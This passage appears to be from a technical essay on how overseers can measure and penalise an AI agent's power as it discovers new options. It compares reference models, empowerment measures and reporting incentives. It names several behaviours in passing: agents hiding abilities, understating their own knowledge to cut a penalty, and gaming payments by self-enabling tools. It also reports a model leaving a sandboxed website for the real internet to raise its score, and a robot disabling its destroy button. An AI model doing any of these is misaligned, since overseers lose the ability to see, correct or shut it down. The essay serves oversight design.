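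Such a monitor would also make mistakes. In a customer-service test, small models called tools that didn't exist, and the variety of error messages they got back looked like influence. In another test, one model left the simulated website for the real internet in 40 percent of its runs, which raised its score. Song and colleagues treat this as a distortion because it didn't help with the task, but someone monitoring for power would want to know about it.

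The rule works best when the agent can learn about an option without using it, as in Halpern and colleagues' model. But an agent that tries door codes one after another learns which code works by opening the door.

### Counting options before the agent finds them

An overseer could also calculate the agent's power in a reference model that includes options the agent doesn't know about, and recalculate it whenever the agent's equipment, permissions or surroundings change. Halpern and colleagues' model already distinguishes available actions from those the agent is aware of, and the overseer would use all the available ones. The office agent's e-mail tool would then count toward its power from the day it was installed, and reading the configuration file would not change the calculated power.

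A penalty on changes in power never applies to an option the agent had from the start, so designers would also need a limit on total power. The overseer would check the agent against this limit before switching it on, when removing a tool is still easy.

The rule fails when the overseer doesn't know about the option either. Halpern and colleagues note that someone who has found five possible actions may not know whether there is a sixth. Their example is a new video-game player who thinks of using the arrow keys but doesn't know that the game also responds to eye movements in front of a webcam. An overseer who had never heard of such controls would leave them out of the reference model.

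Including too much in the reference model causes a different problem. An agent with an internet connection can type any text, and some text would probably get it into almost any system. If the model counts all of these possibilities, the agent's power is close to the maximum from the start, and later acquisitions add little to it. The overseer could count only what a well-informed planner could work out in, say, a day, but would then have to justify the choice of planner and time limit.

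The reference model also treats an agent at a keypad the same whether or not it knows the code, so a leaked code could make the agent far more dangerous without raising its measured power.

### A measure that includes what a person knows

The opposite approach is to build the holder's knowledge into the measure. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, do this for people. They want a robot that increases human power without having to guess what anyone currently wants, so they measure how well a person could achieve many possible goals. A goal is a set of states the person might want, such as all those in which a door is open. For each goal, the robot does three calculations:

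1. It estimates how good each action would look to the person. It assumes that the person has certain beliefs about what other people will do, and expects the robot to take the worst action it hasn't publicly ruled out.
2. It predicts what the person would do. With some probability, the person acts from habit. Otherwise they tend to choose the actions that look better, and a number β sets how reliably they do so.
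3. It calculates the probability V(g) that this behavior would really achieve goal g, using its own knowledge of the world and of what it plans to do.

The person's power, in bits, is then:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

The sum covers all possible goals, and ζ is a number above 1, usually 2, that makes reliable options count for more. When ζ is 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

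Suppose a person at the panel has one press, and the possible goals are an open door and a closed one. Before reading the label, a perfectly rational person can open the door with probability ½ and leave it closed with certainty. Their power is log₂(¼ + 1) = 0.32 bits, and reading the label raises it to 1 bit. At the keypad, learning the code raises their power from about a hundred-millionth of a bit to 1 bit.

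The 0.32 bits happens to equal the capacity of the belief-averaged channel, but the two measures treat false beliefs differently. A person who is certain of the wrong button still has a belief-averaged capacity of 1 bit, but Heitzig and Potham's measure gives 0, because the robot knows the person would press that button. In a version for people who see only part of the world, a person's power depends directly on their memory of what they have observed.

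#### What the measure leads a robot to do

One of Heitzig and Potham's examples resembles the panel. A person wants either task A or task B done, and the robot doesn't know which. The robot can do one of them immediately, wait for the person to press one of two unlabeled buttons, or label the buttons and commit to following the labels. With ζ at 2, doing a task immediately leaves the person with 0 bits. Leaving the buttons unlabeled gives −1 bit if the robot's response depends on the button, because the person can only guess. Labeling them gives a perfectly rational person 1 bit. A robot that maximizes this measure therefore labels the buttons if it expects the person to use the labels well enough.

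Learning about more options can reduce a person's power on this measure. If a person chooses from a menu of k items that each achieve a different goal, their power is highest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). When β and ζ are both 2, the best number is about 6, which gives 1.09 bits. If the person then learns about 14 more items, for a total of 20, they make so many mistakes that their power falls to 0.65 bits.

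Heitzig and Potham also tested the approach in a small grid world, where a locked door kept a simulated person from many of the places they might want to go. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The calculation can therefore produce helpful behavior in a very simple setting, but the simulated person behaved much as the robot's model assumed.

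A robot with this objective may also gain power itself. In another example, it opens boxes of switches, and fewer than half the switches in each box have labels a person can read. The robot hands over the readable switches and keeps the rest, because handing over the others would take time without helping the person, so it ends up controlling more of the world than the person does.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace V(g) with the goal-attainment capability C(g). This is 1 if the person has already achieved the goal. Otherwise it is the expected capability at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. The robot can use any model of human behavior to calculate C(g). Heitzig and Potham justify the measure by proving that a set of conditions leads to the same formula as before, log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ. The conditions include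 that adding an unreachable goal changes nothing, that making an already likely goal more likely at the expense of a less likely one increases power, and that power adds up across independent situations.

They also prove that, for a single choice by a perfectly rational person, this measure with ζ at 1 is never lower than empowerment. It can be lower if the person makes mistakes, which empowerment ignores. Mistakes also give the robot a reason to check its instructions. In one example, where the person gives the wrong command 10 percent of the time, the robot asks for confirmation once before obeying. The 2025 paper said it would ask twice, because the calculation didn't discount the time taken by the final, successful round. In most of the cases Heitzig and Potham analyze, the robot leaves its pause button working but disables a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would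 permanently deprive people of its help.

### Measuring an AI agent the same way

Because such a robot may collect switches and disable its own destroy button, designers might want to measure its power too. An overseer could do the three calculations with the AI agent in the person's place. The resulting score would count discovery as a gain in power, since it rises from 0.32 bits to 1 when the agent reads the label. To count latent options from the start, the overseer would have to replace the agent's predicted behavior with that of an agent that knows everything in the reference model. This second score is 1 bit both before and after the agent reads the label. The difference between the two scores, 0.68 bits before the agent reads the label, shows how much power it has yet to discover.

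Some assumptions are cautious when the aim is to help people but lenient when the aim is to restrain an AI agent. Assuming that a person makes many mistakes and expects the worst from others keeps a robot from overestimating how much it has helped them, but the same assumptions would make an AI agent look weaker than it is. An agent with 20 options scores 0.65 bits if its overseer assumes that β is 2, but the correct score is log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, if the agent chooses perfectly. Squaring the probabilities has a similar effect, because a 10 percent chance of opening a vault adds only 0.01 to the sum. An overseer who penalizes an agent for gaining power should probably keep ζ at 1 and assume that the agent is highly competent.

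The formula also gives every goal the same weight, so learning that a button opens a vault instead of ringing a bell may not change the score. Heitzig and Potham consider giving more weight to more plausible goals. Someone designing a penalty could instead give more weight to more dangerous goals.

The hardest part would be modeling what the agent knows. In Heitzig and Potham's work, a robot models people, but here a person or a weaker program might have to model a more capable AI. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate world models, which they call "wishful thinking". If the agent did the calculation itself, it could reduce its penalty by underestimating what it knows.

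Song and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating power from recorded behavior. They measure how much information the agent's action carries about a randomly chosen later state when the agent acts normally, and call this effective empowerment. It fell when the researchers removed the instruction to reason step by step, even though the available moves stayed the same. The drop was from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods.

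They also compared effective empowerment with the capacity of the true channel, which doesn't depend on the agent's skill. As the puzzles became more complex, the agents' rewards fell, and so did their effective empowerment relative to capacity, meaning they had options they couldn't use.

But an agent can know how to do something and never do it. If it has learned a door code but always walks past the keypad, its actions carry no information about whether the door will open, so its effective empowerment is the same as if it had never learned the code. Penalizing effective empowerment could teach an agent to hide its abilities until it needed them.

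### Requiring the agent to report

The fourth rule requires the agent to report any option it discovers. The overseer adds the option to the reference model, uses the new model to recalculate the agent's power before and after the discovery, and charges nothing for the difference. The overseer charges for concealment if it later finds an option that the agent knew about and didn't report.

Economists have studied how to get an expert to reveal options that others haven't thought of. Piermont (2023), in *Iterated Revelation*, gives the example of an investor who doesn't know that exchange rates matter and a broker who does. Without this information, the investor chooses an investment worth 3 to the investor and 2 to the broker. If the broker explained exchange rates, the investor would switch to a plan worth 5 to the investor and 1 to the broker, so the broker keeps quiet. But if the investor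 promises to keep the original choice unless the broker agrees to replace it, the best plan the broker would accept is worth 4 to the investor and 3 to the broker, so both gain from the disclosure.

Piermont proves that voluntary full disclosure requires this kind of promise. One round may not be enough, because an expert can gain by revealing a little at a time. In a second example, the investor also hasn't heard of the best single investment. The broker gets 0 by saying nothing, 1 by revealing everything and 2 by revealing only that investment. It then takes another round, with a new promise, to get the broker to reveal the rest.

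A similar promise to an AI agent would mean that reporting never lowers its expected reward. Resetting the baseline partly achieves this. In the earlier example of the unlisted internet connection, an agent under attainable utility preservation received a penalty of λ because its report led its operators to close the connection. If the overseer calculates both sides of the comparison without the connection, that penalty disappears. But if the connection would also have increased the agent's task reward by 0.2, the agent still loses 0.2 by reporting it. The overseer would have to add at least that much to the agent's reward or leave the connection open.

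Letting the agent veto the closure would defeat the purpose of oversight, so payment is the safer choice. But an agent could turn on a tool itself, report it as a discovery and collect the payment, so the overseer would need reliable records of when each tool became available.

Piermont also notes that an expert can always pretend to know less than they do, but can't reveal an option they don't know. An overseer can therefore often check a reported option by trying it, but can't tell from silence whether the expert knows of others. The theorem applies to experts who disclose only when it benefits them. Designers may be able to train an agent to report regardless, and they can inspect its logs, so the result is a reason not to rely on incentives alone.

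### Six rules and four cases

To compare the rules, suppose the overseer measures attainable utility for one auxiliary goal that requires the option, with a single attempt and λ at 1. Charges apply to what the agent actually learns, whether or not it foresaw the discovery. The four agents are in these situations:

- The first has to get through the door with the two-button panel to do its task, and reads the label.
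- The second has a task that doesn't involve the door, but searches a desk and finds the keypad code.
- The third has to read a configuration file for its task, and learns from it that it has an e-mail tool nobody had listed.
- The fourth has to copy the note about 3 to the power of 100 into an inventory, and works out the door code without being asked.

| Rule | Panel's label | Keypad code | Unlisted tool | Code worked out by thought |
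|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for everything learned | 0.5 | About 1 | 1 | About 1, if the overseer can tell |
| Charge beyond what the task needs | 0 | About 1 | 0 | About 1, if the overseer can tell |
| Restrict use until approved | 0, free to use | 0, has to ask | 0, has to ask | 0, has to ask |
| Use a richer reference model | 0, already counted | 0, already counted | 0, never counted | 0, already counted |
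| Require a report | 0 if reported | 0 if reported | 0 if reported, then counted | 0 if reported |
| Charge for nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the full charge penalizes the first agent for information it needs. The charge for unnecessary information misses the unlisted tool because reading the file was part of the job, and the reference model misses it because the overseer didn't know about the tool. A list of permitted actions still blocks the tool's use, though a list of forbidden actions would not.

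When the fourth agent works out the code, the two rules that charge for learning depend on the overseer noticing the calculation, which may leave no trace outside the agent. The list and the reference model don't depend on this. The list checks what the agent types, if the system can recognize a door code, and the reference model has counted the door since the agent arrived at the keypad.

The last three of the intermediate rules can work together. If the third agent reports the e-mail tool, the overseer can block it while adding it to the reference model and checking the installation records, which show that the agent has had it all along. But the chess-playing agent that Everitt and colleagues describe could get past all three rules, because it is allowed to type text and could work out a command that nobody else knows about without reporting it.
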